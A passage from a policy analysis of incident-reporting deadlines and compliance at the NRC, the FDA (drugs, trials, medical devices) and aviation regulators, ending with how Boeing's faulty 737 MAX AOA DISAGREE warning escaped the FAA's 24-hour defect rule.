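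Another commenter estimated that each company holding a reactor license evaluates 30 to 40 events a year that turn out not to need a report. A company with a two-reactor plant makes about five reports a year, so it would examine and reject six to nine events for each one it reports. This is a single estimate from a side that wanted the requirement abolished, but the workload is plausible.

Many of these rejections rest on words whose meaning people dispute, so some of the rejected events may really be missing reports.

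Clearer guidance can greatly reduce the number of reports. Before 2014, the NRC received hundreds of reports a year about the loss of emergency capabilities. In July of that year, the Nuclear Energy Institute published a guide to which losses plants should report, and the NRC endorsed it in September. The NRC says it now receives 50 to 60 such reports a year, under the same eight-hour deadline.

The fall is good evidence that the number of reports a regulator has to handle can depend more on the definition of an event than on the deadline. The NRC may still have lost useful reports. The industry wrote the guide, and the agency did not say in its reply whether any of the reports it stopped receiving had been useful.

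### The 2024 proposal to drop six categories

In July 2021, the NRC's commissioners let the staff work on a new rule on two conditions. The staff could not shift the companies' job of gathering, checking and passing on information to resident inspectors. They also had to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits or the NRC would lose too much awareness of events at the plants.

In June 2024, Furstenau sent the commissioners a draft that would end six kinds of telephone report. The staff had concluded that these reports were not important to safety, did not require prompt action by the NRC, or concerned events the agency could track in other ways. Based on average rates since 2000, the six kinds make up about 70 percent of non-emergency reports. Plants would still have to call about a scram like Susquehanna's, but not about an air conditioning fault like the one at Grand Gulf.

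The staff kept the categories that depend on the disputed words "seriously" and "significantly", and issued draft guidance to clarify them. They proposed to drop the category that depends on "could", another disputed word. Plants would also be able to submit some of the remaining reports through a website, which the staff expected to save a company half an hour per report.

The estimated net benefit was about $3.7 million over the remaining life of the fleet, which the staff assumed would last until about 2085. That figure discounts future savings by 7 percent a year; without discounting, it is $8.1 million, or about $5,700 for each year a reactor operates. More than half of the benefit would go to the NRC, although in 2000 the agency had expected no meaningful savings from receiving fewer reports.

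Even this modest estimate is probably too high. The staff assumed that the change would spare each reactor 2.6 reports a year, more than the recent total of 2.3 per reactor. The higher figure comes from averages since 2000, which include the years before clearer guidance reduced reports about emergency capabilities. The total savings also work out to about eight hours of company time per report, but the staff's table lists 100 hours, which would make the total about 12 times larger.

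The staff also considered keeping the reports but giving plants longer to make them. By the NRC's figures, this would have cost about $640,000 more than it saved, because companies would still write every report and the agency would still review it. But the staff put no dollar value on the main benefit of a longer deadline, which is leaving operators undisturbed during an event.

Furstenau acknowledged that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. Those events would no longer appear in the operations center's database or among its public reports. For three of the categories, plants would still have to file a written report within 60 days. For news releases, contaminated patients and lost emergency capabilities, the NRC would rely on its normal inspections. In 2021, however, the agency had argued that it might need to act immediately when a plant lost those capabilities.

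### The staff dissent

One NRC employee formally refused to concur with the proposal, objecting that it would make the agency less open and that the staff had not fully considered new reactor designs. On the conditions the commissioners had set, the employee argued that the work would shift to resident inspectors after all, and that the staff had not shown how the NRC could stay well informed without relying on them.

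Furstenau replied in the paper that inspectors would not have to gather or report anything beyond what existing procedures required. That may be formally true, but the NRC's Friday-night argument against the industry applies here too. If an emergency generator started in response to a real loss of power on a Friday night, and the reactor did not scram, the plant might not have to call headquarters. The agency might then learn of it from an inspector on Monday, or from a written report up to 60 days later.

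In an alternate view, a staff member proposed a less drastic change. The NRC would keep the reports of emergency cooling, safety system start-ups and possible losses of a safety function, but consider allowing more than eight hours for them. It would also keep the reports of lost emergency capabilities, or at least ask the states before dropping them how that might affect the states' ability to protect the public. This would preserve more information than the staff's proposal and directly address the complaint about distraction.

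### What has happened since

An NRC list of staff papers from 2024 includes the proposal but shows no decision on it by the commissioners. In *50.72 Proposed Rule*, NRC project manager Sieracki presented a schedule that would have sent them a final rule in February 2026. In July 2026, the regulation still contained all six categories.

By then the issue had become part of a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, which Executive Order 14300 mandated in May 2025, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's September 2026 proposal under this order also covers earthquake design, control room staffing, plant decommissioning and the rules on defective parts that applied at Cook.

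The NRC published the proposal on September 24 and accepted comments until November 9, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The public had 46 days to comment on the whole package, although the staff had planned in 2024 to allow 60 days for the reporting changes alone.

gHale describes the change to non-emergency reports only as an update, without listing the categories it would affect, so the NRC may or may not have adopted the staff's choices from 2024. The shorter list for new reactor designs gives some indication of what the agency is willing to drop, since it already omits at least three of the six categories.

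## Why do drug companies have 15 days to report serious side effects, and how often are they late?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug companies 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect because it wants reports with enough medical detail to be useful. It has argued that a shorter limit would bring in more incomplete reports, citing its "experience" but no data. From 2004 to 2014, about one report in ten arrived late, and companies were late more often when the patient had died.

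A single report seldom proves that a drug caused harm, because a patient who has a heart attack after taking a new drug might have had one anyway. The FDA treats the report as a possible sign of a problem and investigates before it writes to doctors, changes the drug's label or, in rare cases, removes the drug from the market. It can therefore wait longer for a report than the NRC, which may have to respond while an event is under way.

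### From a doctor's letter to the FDA

Suppose a drug company receives a letter on March 2 from a doctor reporting that a patient who takes its cholesterol drug is in the hospital with liver failure. Section 314.80, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), requires the company to review the letter promptly, as it must review safety information from any source in any country.

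The company first checks that it has the minimum facts for a report. Regulators generally expect four: a patient, a person who made the report, a drug and an event. The FDA proposed a rule in 2003 that defined this minimum, but the current regulation, section 314.80, still does not.

The company then decides whether the event is both serious and unexpected. It usually does not have to decide whether the drug caused it, because the regulation covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A company that files a report may still deny that its drug was responsible. The main exception is for events in studies of an approved drug, which the company must report within 15 days only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them.

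If the liver failure is serious and unexpected, the company must report it as soon as possible and no later than March 17, which is 15 calendar days after it received the letter. When the patient fell ill does not affect the deadline.

The company must also investigate. If the hospital sends biopsy results on March 20, the company has 15 days, until April 4, to send a follow-up report. If the hospital never answers, the company should keep a record of its attempts to get the results.

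Sometimes the letter goes to a distributor whose name is on the label. The distributor can report to the company that holds the drug's approval instead of to the FDA, but must do so within five days. That company then has 15 days to report to the FDA, so the FDA may wait 20 days in all.

Events that are not both serious and unexpected go into periodic reports. For the first three years after a drug's approval, the company sends these every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end. After that it sends them once a year, within 60 days of the approval anniversary. An event the company hears about early in an annual period can therefore take about 14 months to reach the FDA.

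### What counts as serious and unexpected

The FDA can learn of a side effect more than a year later if the company puts it in a periodic report instead of a 15-day report. The definitions of "serious" and "unexpected" determine which report is required, so they matter more than the exact length of the deadline.

An event is serious if the patient dies, is at immediate risk of death, enters the hospital or has to stay there longer, suffers a lasting or significant disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other events can count if a doctor judges that the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. For example, an asthma-like allergic attack that requires intensive treatment in an emergency room can be serious even if the patient isn't admitted to the hospital.

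An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist might have predicted it from the drug's chemistry. An event is also unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than what the label lists. For example, if the cholesterol drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

This test is fairly easy to apply because the company compares the event with the drug's FDA-approved label. It also excludes some very severe events from the 15-day reports. For example, if the label lists fatal liver failure, the company can wait until the next periodic report to include a patient's death from it.

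In the preamble to its 1985 *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the FDA defended not requiring a 15-day report for each serious reaction already on the label. It reasoned that another report of a known reaction mainly helps to show whether the reaction is more frequent than doctors had assumed. Companies did have to file a 15-day report if they found a significant increase in the frequency of a known serious reaction, but the FDA abolished that requirement in June 1997. A sudden rise in liver failures therefore no longer requires a 15-day report if liver failure is already on the drug's label.

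Companies have also disputed the meaning of "serious". When the FDA proposed a new definition in 1994, it received 25 comments opposing a phrase about medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Some objected that the phrase was too vague and others that it conflicted with international standards, and the FDA replaced it with the international wording. The FDA also received eight comments asking what counted as a disability, and one asking about nausea that keeps a person home from work. It answered in its *Expedited Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1997) that nausea, headaches and sprained ankles do not count.

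The FDA received five comments against counting an event as life-threatening if the person who first reported it thinks so, since that person might be a patient with no medical training. It kept the wording because its form shows who made the report. The decision was sensible because a company that could overrule the reporter could easily turn a 15-day report into a periodic one.

### Seven days for drugs still in trials

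Drugs that are still in clinical trials fall under a different regulation, section 312.32, which has two limits. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, has seven calendar days to tell the FDA about an unexpected reaction that killed a participant or put one at immediate risk of death. It has 15 calendar days for other serious and unexpected reactions, and must send those reports to every doctor running a trial of the drug as well as to the FDA, according to eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. (IND stands for "investigational new drug".)

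The shorter limit for drugs in trials makes sense because doctors know less about them and the sponsor can immediately stop giving them to participants. A death linked to an approved drug still falls under the 15-day limit.

The sponsor of a trial also has to judge whether the drug caused an event, and should report it only if there is evidence that it did. A single case of severe liver injury can be enough, because the injury is rare and often caused by drugs. A torn tendon is not a typical drug reaction, but one or more cases can be enough if tendons seldom tear in the kind of people taking the drug. A single heart attack among elderly participants is almost no evidence, so the sponsor has to compare the group taking the drug with a group that is not, and report if heart attacks are more frequent in the group taking it.

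Because this judgment takes time, the 15 days start only when the sponsor determines that the event qualifies, whereas the seven days start when the sponsor first receives the information. A sponsor that decides slowly can therefore delay the start of the 15 days. The FDA's web page summarizing the rules, *IND Application Reporting*, instead counts the 15 days from initial receipt, so a cautious sponsor would use the earlier date.

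### Where the 15 days came from

The 15-day limit is older than the current regulation. Before 1985, companies had 15 working days to report any unexpected side effect, even a mild one. The FDA then proposed giving them 30 working days for nearly all side effects, serious or not, and keeping a 15-day limit only for deaths and life-threatening reactions that were not on the label.

Many commenters opposed this proposal, arguing that the FDA and the companies would spend too much time on trivial, familiar reactions and too little on dangerous new ones. The FDA agreed, and its 1985 rule required companies to report serious and unexpected events within 15 working days and most others periodically.

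Some commenters wanted companies to report deaths and life-threatening reactions immediately, within 24 hours or within a week. The FDA refused because it expected a limit shorter than 15 working days to bring many more incomplete reports, which would "clog up the system with useless information". It was then receiving almost 40,000 reports a year and had a small staff to review them. It said 15 working days, in its experience, gave companies enough time to collect the facts for a meaningful report.

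The FDA's reasoning supports a limit longer than a day, but does not show that 15 working days is better than 10 or 20. The FDA did not say how long companies took to collect the facts, or how many reports would be incomplete under a one-week limit. It could also have accepted a brief notice within a few days and a full report later, as the NRC does with its telephone calls.

The FDA changed the deadline from working days to calendar days in 1997. Regulators and drug companies in the United States, the European Union and Japan had been writing common standards through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). In March 1995, the FDA published E2A, the ICH guideline on urgent safety reports. E2A dealt with drugs in trials, but the FDA applied many of its definitions and time limits to approved drugs as well, for consistency and simplicity.

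The change shortened one limit and lengthened two others. Companies with approved drugs had six fewer days to report, because 15 working days is 21 calendar days if there are no holidays.

| Report | Before the 1997 rule | Under the 1997 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drug, serious and unexpected event | 15 working days (about 21 calendar days) | 15 calendar days |
| Drug in trials, serious and unexpected event | 10 working days (about 14 calendar days) | 15 calendar days |
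| Drug in trials, unexpected death or life-threatening event | 3 working days (3 to 5 calendar days) | 7 calendar days |

The FDA presented these changes as a way to match the international standard, not as a response to evidence about how much time companies need. By the argument it made in 1985, cutting six days from the limit for approved drugs should have led to more incomplete reports. It also gave companies more time to report deaths in trials, which are the most urgent reports.

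The FDA gave no empirical basis for choosing 15 days in 1985, and its stated reason in 1997 was consistency. The deadline may still be reasonable, but lawmakers who use the same number elsewhere, as California has for frontier AI developers, cannot cite an FDA test to support it.

### One report in ten was late

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how well companies kept to the limit. The study covered all 1,613,079 initial 15-day reports that the FDA received from January 2004 through June 2014, using the agency's database of side effects, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System.

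Each report gives the date the company says it received the information. Ma and colleagues counted the days from that date until the FDA received the report, and found that 160,383 reports, or 9.94 percent, took longer than 15 days. Of these, 40,464 concerned patients who had died.

Slightly more than half of the late reports arrived within 90 days. Of all reports, 2.19 percent took between 91 and 180 days, and 2.47 percent, or almost 40,000 reports, took more than 180 days, according to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015). These figures do not show how many reports were only a day or two late, a delay that would do little harm to a search for patterns.

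Companies sent 88.3 percent of the reports about deaths on time, compared with 90.7 percent of the others, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Reports of deaths were thus late about a quarter more often. The difference remained when the researchers took account of the patient's age, sex and weight, how many other drugs the patient took, who had told the company, and whether the report was on paper or electronic, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. This suggests that reports of deaths weren't late more often simply because they were more complicated.

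Ma and colleagues thought that companies might spend extra time verifying reports of deaths, but noted that the regulation does not allow this. Kenneth Getz of Tufts University partly defended the companies, arguing that speed should not come before accuracy, according to BioPharma Dive. This is a reasonable defense of a report that takes 20 days but a poor one of a report that takes 200, because a company that is still checking the facts can send what it has and correct it in a follow-up report.

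Marinovic offered two broader explanations: either the regulation is unreasonable or the FDA enforces it too weakly (Andrews, 2015, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*). Companies met the deadline for nine reports in ten, so 15 days seems reasonable for most cases.

The results describe an earlier reporting system. In June 2014, the last month of the study, the FDA issued *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014), which made electronic reporting compulsory. This removed any delay from posting paper forms and entering them by hand, so a smaller share of reports may be slightly late now. The change is less likely to have affected reports that companies held for six months.

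### What the lateness figures leave out

The true rate of late reporting was probably higher than 9.94 percent. Companies supply the date of receipt, and a false date can make a late report appear on time. For example, if a sales representative hears about a death and tells the safety department three weeks later, the company might record the later date. A company can also call a serious event "not serious" and put it in a periodic report, which would have kept it out of the study. The FDA has sent companies letters complaining of both practices, according to Andrews.

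The study also could not count events that nobody reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported. Most of these probably never reached a drug company, because a patient did not mention them or a doctor did not connect them with the drug. In those cases the company broke no rule, because its 15 days never started.

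Even when a report reaches the FDA, most of the delay can come before the deadline starts. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives the time between when a reaction began and when the FDA received the report for six drugs. For three drugs with known reactions, the medians were between 99 and 126 days. For the other three, whose reactions doctors did not yet know about, the medians were 173 days for the smoking-cessation drug varenicline, 238 for the diabetes drug exenatide and about 328 for the antibiotic telithromycin.

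These times fell sharply after the FDA warned the public. The median dropped to 16 days for telithromycin, 57 for varenicline and 87 for exenatide. Doctors learn from a warning what to look for, and this seems to have saved far more time than any plausible change to the companies' deadline could. Cutting the limit from 15 days to five would have saved at most 10 of telithromycin's 328 days.

### Medical devices have a worse record

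Makers of medical devices such as insulin pumps and pacemakers have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction, and five working days to report certain high-risk events. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how promptly they reported these events.

The researchers examined 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from September 2019 through December 2022. As in the drug study, they counted the days from the date the company said it had learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report.

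| | Approved drugs, 2004–2014 | Medical devices, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 15 days | 30 days |
| Initial reports | 1,613,079 | 4,432,548 |
| On time | 90.1% | 71.0% |
| Late, but within 180 days | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | Not given | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million late reports. This total includes 685,094 reports with missing or impossible dates, such as a report that seems to have reached the FDA before the company knew of the event. Some of these may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16 percent of those with usable dates.

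Two-thirds of the late device reports took more than six months, compared with a quarter of the late drug reports. Device makers did not comply better despite having twice as long to report, but the two industries differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of the time limits.

Reports of deaths were late less often than other device reports, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. About 7 percent of the 13,587 death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. But 22.4 percent of reports about the riskiest class of devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for the least risky class.

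Three companies, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. A single glucose monitor accounted for 7 percent of them. Its maker had steadily filed reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.

This case shows that a regulator can receive a steady flow of reports and still be missing some. Before the recall, the monitor's record showed only reports filed on time. Everhart told Schneider that the FDA seems unable to stop late reporting until it has already happened, because the late reports come in such large batches.

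Everhart and colleagues could not determine why the reports were late. Companies may have withheld them deliberately or needed time to verify them. The researchers also could not identify patients harmed by the delays.

### Few penalties for lateness

If a drug company fails to report serious side effects, the FDA can fine it or withdraw approval of the drug, which ends sales. The Star Tribune reported in 2015 that the agency rarely withdraws or restricts an approval.

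Rita Redberg, then the editor of the journal that published the drug study, wrote that the FDA had taken no disciplinary action against companies for missing the deadline, and that this encouraged delay. The FDA had sent warning letters, which carry no penalty. Redberg suggested that the agency consider suspending sales of a drug or revoking its approval.

Withdrawing a drug's approval is too severe a penalty for most late reports. Patients who depend on the drug would lose it because the company reported late, and companies know that the FDA will hesitate to withdraw it. A smaller penalty that the FDA applied regularly would be more credible.

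Companies have paid large penalties in cases that involved more than late reports. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over two anemia drugs and two painkillers, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges about several drugs, including one that it had withheld safety data about the diabetes drug Avandia. These cases may discourage companies from hiding a danger, but they give companies little reason to worry about sending an ordinary report on day 40.

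Inspections are one way to find reports that a company never sent. Under an older FDA inspection manual, inspectors who found serious deficiencies were to copy the company's written procedures and check whether it had enough qualified staff. If they could not examine every report, they were to focus on the drugs most likely to have unexpected side effects.

To reduce the need for penalties, Everhart and colleagues proposed that the FDA or an independent organization publish the names of companies with many late reports. Three companies submitted more than half of the late device reports, so such a list could do a lot of good at little cost.

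Ma and colleagues preferred that patients and doctors report directly to the FDA. In 2013, only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went directly to the agency, Ma told Andrews. Direct reporting would prevent a company from delaying these reports. But the FDA would then have to collect missing medical details itself or ask the company to do so, and the company would still have to report whatever it learned from other sources.

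### Too many reports from trials

For drugs still in trials, the problem is instead that companies send the FDA too many reports. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials reported that the agency's office for cancer and blood diseases had received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day. They reviewed a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them, or 14 percent, informative.

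Most of the others should not have been urgent reports. Only 38 of the 160 described an event that was serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug, the three criteria for an urgent report. In more than half of the 160, the event was already listed in the document that tells doctors about the drug's known risks (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). Of the 38 that qualified, the officials classed 16 as "anticipated".

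Cancer trials may be an extreme case, because their participants are very ill and many die or are hospitalized whatever drug they take. The FDA officials also made the judgments themselves, and a report that seems useless alone may become useful when a second one arrives. Even so, they warned that so many reports can make real dangers harder to detect. Sponsors must also send most of these reports to every participating doctor, so one needless report about a drug that 200 doctors are testing wastes the time of all 200.

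The FDA had already tried to fix this in September 2010, when it issued the rule that requires evidence of causation and tells sponsors to compare groups of patients when a single case can't establish it. The number of reports per drug program then rose slightly. The guidance on lost emergency capabilities that the NRC endorsed in 2014 was much more successful at reducing reports.

The officials said the failure occurred because companies feared legal liability, faced different reporting rules in other countries, and did not know how large a difference between groups required a report. A sponsor loses very little by sending a needless report but may face lawsuits if it withholds one about a real danger. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

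The FDA tried again on December 16, 2025, when it announced final guidance in its *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025). Under the guidance, sponsors should plan how they will analyze safety data from many patients together, and one of its aims is to reduce needless reports, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025).

In many trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The sponsor may have to break that secrecy to do such an analysis, because it compares the two groups. The final guidance changed the FDA's recommended methods so that sponsors would need to do this less often, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances*. It also updated the instructions for sending reports electronically. But the guidance only makes recommendations, and it cannot change other countries' rules or remove the threat of lawsuits.

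## How quickly must aviation problems be reported, and do companies comply?

American aviation has three main deadlines. An aircraft's operator must tell the NTSB about an accident immediately. A manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the FAA about certain dangerous defects, and an airline has 96 hours to tell the FAA about a listed mechanical failure. Ma and colleagues measured how often drug companies miss their deadlines, but nobody seems to have done the same for aviation. There is good evidence, though, that some aviation reports never arrive.

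The manufacturers' 24-hour deadline is also weaker than it looks, because the clock starts only when the company decides it has a reportable defect. Boeing took more than a year to tell the FAA that a cockpit warning did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft, yet it may not have missed the deadline.

Aviation regulators therefore also rely on confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties in return.

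### Accidents: immediately

Aircraft operators must notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available", according to eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. The regulation sets no deadline in hours. It applies to accidents, to 12 listed kinds of serious incident, and to overdue aircraft that the operator believes have crashed. The listed incidents include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

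The regulation gives no reason for the urgency, but the operator's other duties suggest that investigators need to hear quickly, before evidence is disturbed. The operator must preserve the wreckage, cargo and flight recorders until the NTSB takes custody. It may move wreckage only to free people, protect the wreckage from further damage or protect the public, but evidence on a busy runway will not stay undisturbed for long.

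The caller gives whatever information is available, including the aircraft's position, the number of people killed or seriously injured, and any explosives or radioactive cargo. The operator must file a written report on an accident within 10 days. For a listed incident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one, so the agency may receive only a call about a fire that hurt nobody.

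Airlines must report accidents immediately, but they may not know right away whether an event counts as one. An event is an accident if someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. One test of a serious injury is a hospital stay of more than 48 hours. For example, turbulence might throw a passenger against the ceiling, and doctors might find nothing broken but keep the passenger in for observation. If no other test applies, the airline will not know for two days whether it has had an accident.

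### Airlines: 96 hours

Airlines send the FAA "service difficulty reports" about mechanical problems. eCFR's *Records and Reports* lists 17 kinds of problem, including smoke in the cabin, an engine shutdown caused by ice, a crack larger than the manufacturer allows, and an emergency slide that fails a test. An airline must also report any other defect that "in its opinion" has endangered or may endanger an aircraft.

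In practice, airlines have more than 96 hours to report, because the 96 hours start at the end of a reporting day that runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m. If smoke enters a cabin at 10 a.m. on a Monday, the reporting day ends on Tuesday morning and the 96 hours run out on Saturday morning. A report due on a Saturday may arrive on the following Monday, so the airline has a week.

The limit was 72 hours until January 2006, when the FAA (2005) extended it to 96. The FAA expected that airlines with more time to prepare their reports would file fewer supplements later. It also let airlines file electronically and told them to send reports straight to its office in Oklahoma City instead of through a local inspector. It estimated that the changes together would save the industry $16 million to $39 million over ten years, but did not publish an estimate of how many more reports would be complete after 96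 hours than after 72.

The FAA had first adopted the 96-hour limit in a broader rule, *Service Difficulty Reports* (2000), which never took effect. Several airlines wanted still more time. American Airlines asked for 10 days if it had to report how long each failed component had been in use. Others wanted the time limit to start when the aircraft returned to service, which could be weeks after a mechanic found the problem.

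The FAA refused, saying that the clock had always started at discovery and that even a report without a cause "may be the first indication of a problem" and could alert other airlines. This is a good argument for a short deadline, but it is slightly at odds with the decision to add a day so that reports would be more complete. The regulation still forbids airlines to withhold a report because some information is missing.

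The extra day probably did little harm. The Regional Airline Association told the FAA that the agency used to publish the reports in "huge paper documents several months later". Taking four days to report instead of three makes little difference when other airlines wait months for the warning. By 2000 the reports were available on the internet, which sped up warnings more than a shorter deadline could have.

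Some operators, such as managers of shared-ownership aircraft programs, still have the old limit of 72 hours for similar reports, according to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*. The airline rule had no specific deadline for defects found while an aircraft was in a hangar for weeks of maintenance. ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports* describes the guidance the FAA issued on this in February 2012.

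### Reports that never arrived

The clearest evidence that airlines left events unreported comes from the FAA. Two American airliners had crashed immediately after unexplained rolls, and the FAA knew of other aircraft that had rolled, pitched or turned without a command from the pilots. In some of these events, the pilots needed the full movement of the controls to recover. Airlines could have reported such events under the "in its opinion" clause, but the FAA found no indication in its database that they were doing so.

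The airlines had not necessarily broken the rule, because they had no duty to report an event unless they thought it had endangered the aircraft.

The FAA tried to fix this in 2000 by adding malfunctions of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight controls to the list, and by deleting "in its opinion". Delta Air Lines objected that the deletion would remove flexibility and lead to disputes with inspectors who read the rule differently. The FAA replied that flexibility was the problem, because airlines were reporting inconsistently and the agency could not analyze trends from such data.

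The airlines said that the new rule would cost far more than the FAA had estimated, partly because they expected to file many more reports. The FAA did not accept all of their figures, but it conceded that its own might be too low. It postponed the rule four times and withdrew it in 2005, but kept the longer deadline. The current rule still contains the words "in its opinion" and has no separate entry for flight controls that move on their own. Operators must tell the NTSB immediately about a flight control failure, but this only partly fills the gap, because the NTSB investigates single events and the FAA's database is meant to reveal patterns.

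Air traffic control has had a different problem, which is misclassified reports. In the United States the FAA both employs most controllers and regulates them, so facilities report these controllers' mistakes to the controllers' own employer. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that managers at a radar facility serving Dallas had deliberately misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, recording controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as events that broke no rule. All 62 events were on record, so checking whether reports were on time would have found nothing wrong.

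In 2012, the FAA replaced its system for reporting air traffic controllers' errors. Facilities now file "mandatory occurrence reports" on listed events, such as two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, without first deciding who was at fault. This removes one reason to misclassify an event. The FAA also has software that detects many of these events from radar data, so it can find some that facilities did not report. Drug and nuclear regulators mostly lack a way to do this.

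### Manufacturers: 24 hours, after the company decides

In March 1969 the FAA proposed that a manufacturer report a dangerous failure or defect within four hours. Many commenters called the deadline unreasonably short, because a company would have no time to investigate what an airline had told it. The FAA agreed that a manufacturer should first confirm the problem and make a preliminary analysis of its effects, and in February 1970 it extended the limit to 24 hours.

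The FAA made some concessions but refused to wait until the manufacturer had solved the problem or told its customers, as some commenters wanted. The agency said it needed the earliest possible notice so it could take mandatory action, such as issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair aircraft.

Under the February version, the 24 hours would have started when the company discovered the problem or heard of it. The FAA postponed this rule from April to November 30, 1970. Critics then complained that any failure, even of a single rivet, could result in a hazard to flight, so manufacturers would have to report everything. On November 28, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the FAA published a replacement.

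The replacement listed 13 dangerous occurrences, such as fires, engine failures and the loss of more than one airspeed instrument. It also changed when the reporting period began, giving a company 24 hours from the time it "has determined" that a reportable failure had occurred. The company had to report a defect that had not yet caused trouble only if it determined that the defect could lead to one of the 13 occurrences. The FAA explained that reports of unconfirmed problems would be of no value to it. It consulted industry representatives but did not ask for public comment, saying there was no time.

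The list was a sensible answer to the complaint about rivets. The new starting point is harder to defend, because the FAA had already lengthened the limit from four hours to 24 to give manufacturers time for a preliminary investigation. It then let the 24 hours start only after that investigation ended, and it set no limit on how long a company could take to make its determination. A drug company must report within 15 days of receiving a doctor's letter, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion by then.

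This wording has lasted more than half a century. In the version of section 21.3 on LegalFix, a legal reference site, the 24 hours start when the company makes its determination. A copy that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 also exempts failures that the company "determines" resulted from improper maintenance or use.

### The warning on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle of attack (AOA), which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If they disagree by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message "AOA DISAGREE" is supposed to appear on the pilots' displays. The message was part of the FAA-approved design, and Boeing intended it to be standard on every aircraft.

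In 2017, a few months after airlines began to receive the MAX, Boeing engineers found that the software did not work this way. The message could appear only if the airline had bought an optional display of the angle itself. Most airlines had not, and a House committee that investigated the aircraft later reported that the warning did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet.

Boeing said in a statement on May 5, 2019 that its engineers then followed the company's standard process, and that a review by several experts concluded that the missing message did not adversely affect safety. Boeing decided to correct the software in the next planned update, which the committee's leaders said was due in 2020, three years after the discovery. The company did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and it continued to deliver aircraft with the fault.

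On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One of its two sensors was reading about 21 degrees too high, and an automatic system relying on it had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing told the FAA about the faulty warning in the weeks after the crash. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, later told Congress that he was not happy with the delay, which he put at 13 months.

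Section 21.3 gave Boeing 24 hours to report a defect, but only if the company determined that the defect could lead to one of the listed occurrences. The list in the 1970 rule does not mention a failed warning message. The closest entry covers the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, and the same entry appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the edition for the year of the discovery. Boeing's reviewers had concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and under that conclusion the 24-hour deadline did not apply.

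Boeing may have broken a different rule. The FAA told the House committee in 2020 that safety regulations had not required the message, but that it had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design. Boeing was therefore delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design, even though its duty to report defects may not have applied.

It is uncertain how much an earlier report would have changed. When the FAA reviewed the fault after the crash, it also classed the risk as low, so it might have done little if told in 2017. But airlines and their mechanics would probably have known that the message was missing. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing message as a contributing factor in the crash. The same aircraft had the same trouble on a flight the evening before. The investigators reasoned that, without the message, that flight's crew could not report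 it and mechanics could not use it to find the bad sensor.

The version of the rule that the FAA abandoned in 1970 might not have helped either. Its deadline would have run from discovery, but only for defects that could result in a hazard to flight, and Boeing had concluded that this one could not. Boeing alone judged how serious the fault was, and nobody outside the company knew there was a judgment to check. A duty to report every known difference between the approved design and the delivered aircraft, perhaps in a monthly list, would have informed the FAA of the fault without requiring Boeing to judge it dangerous.

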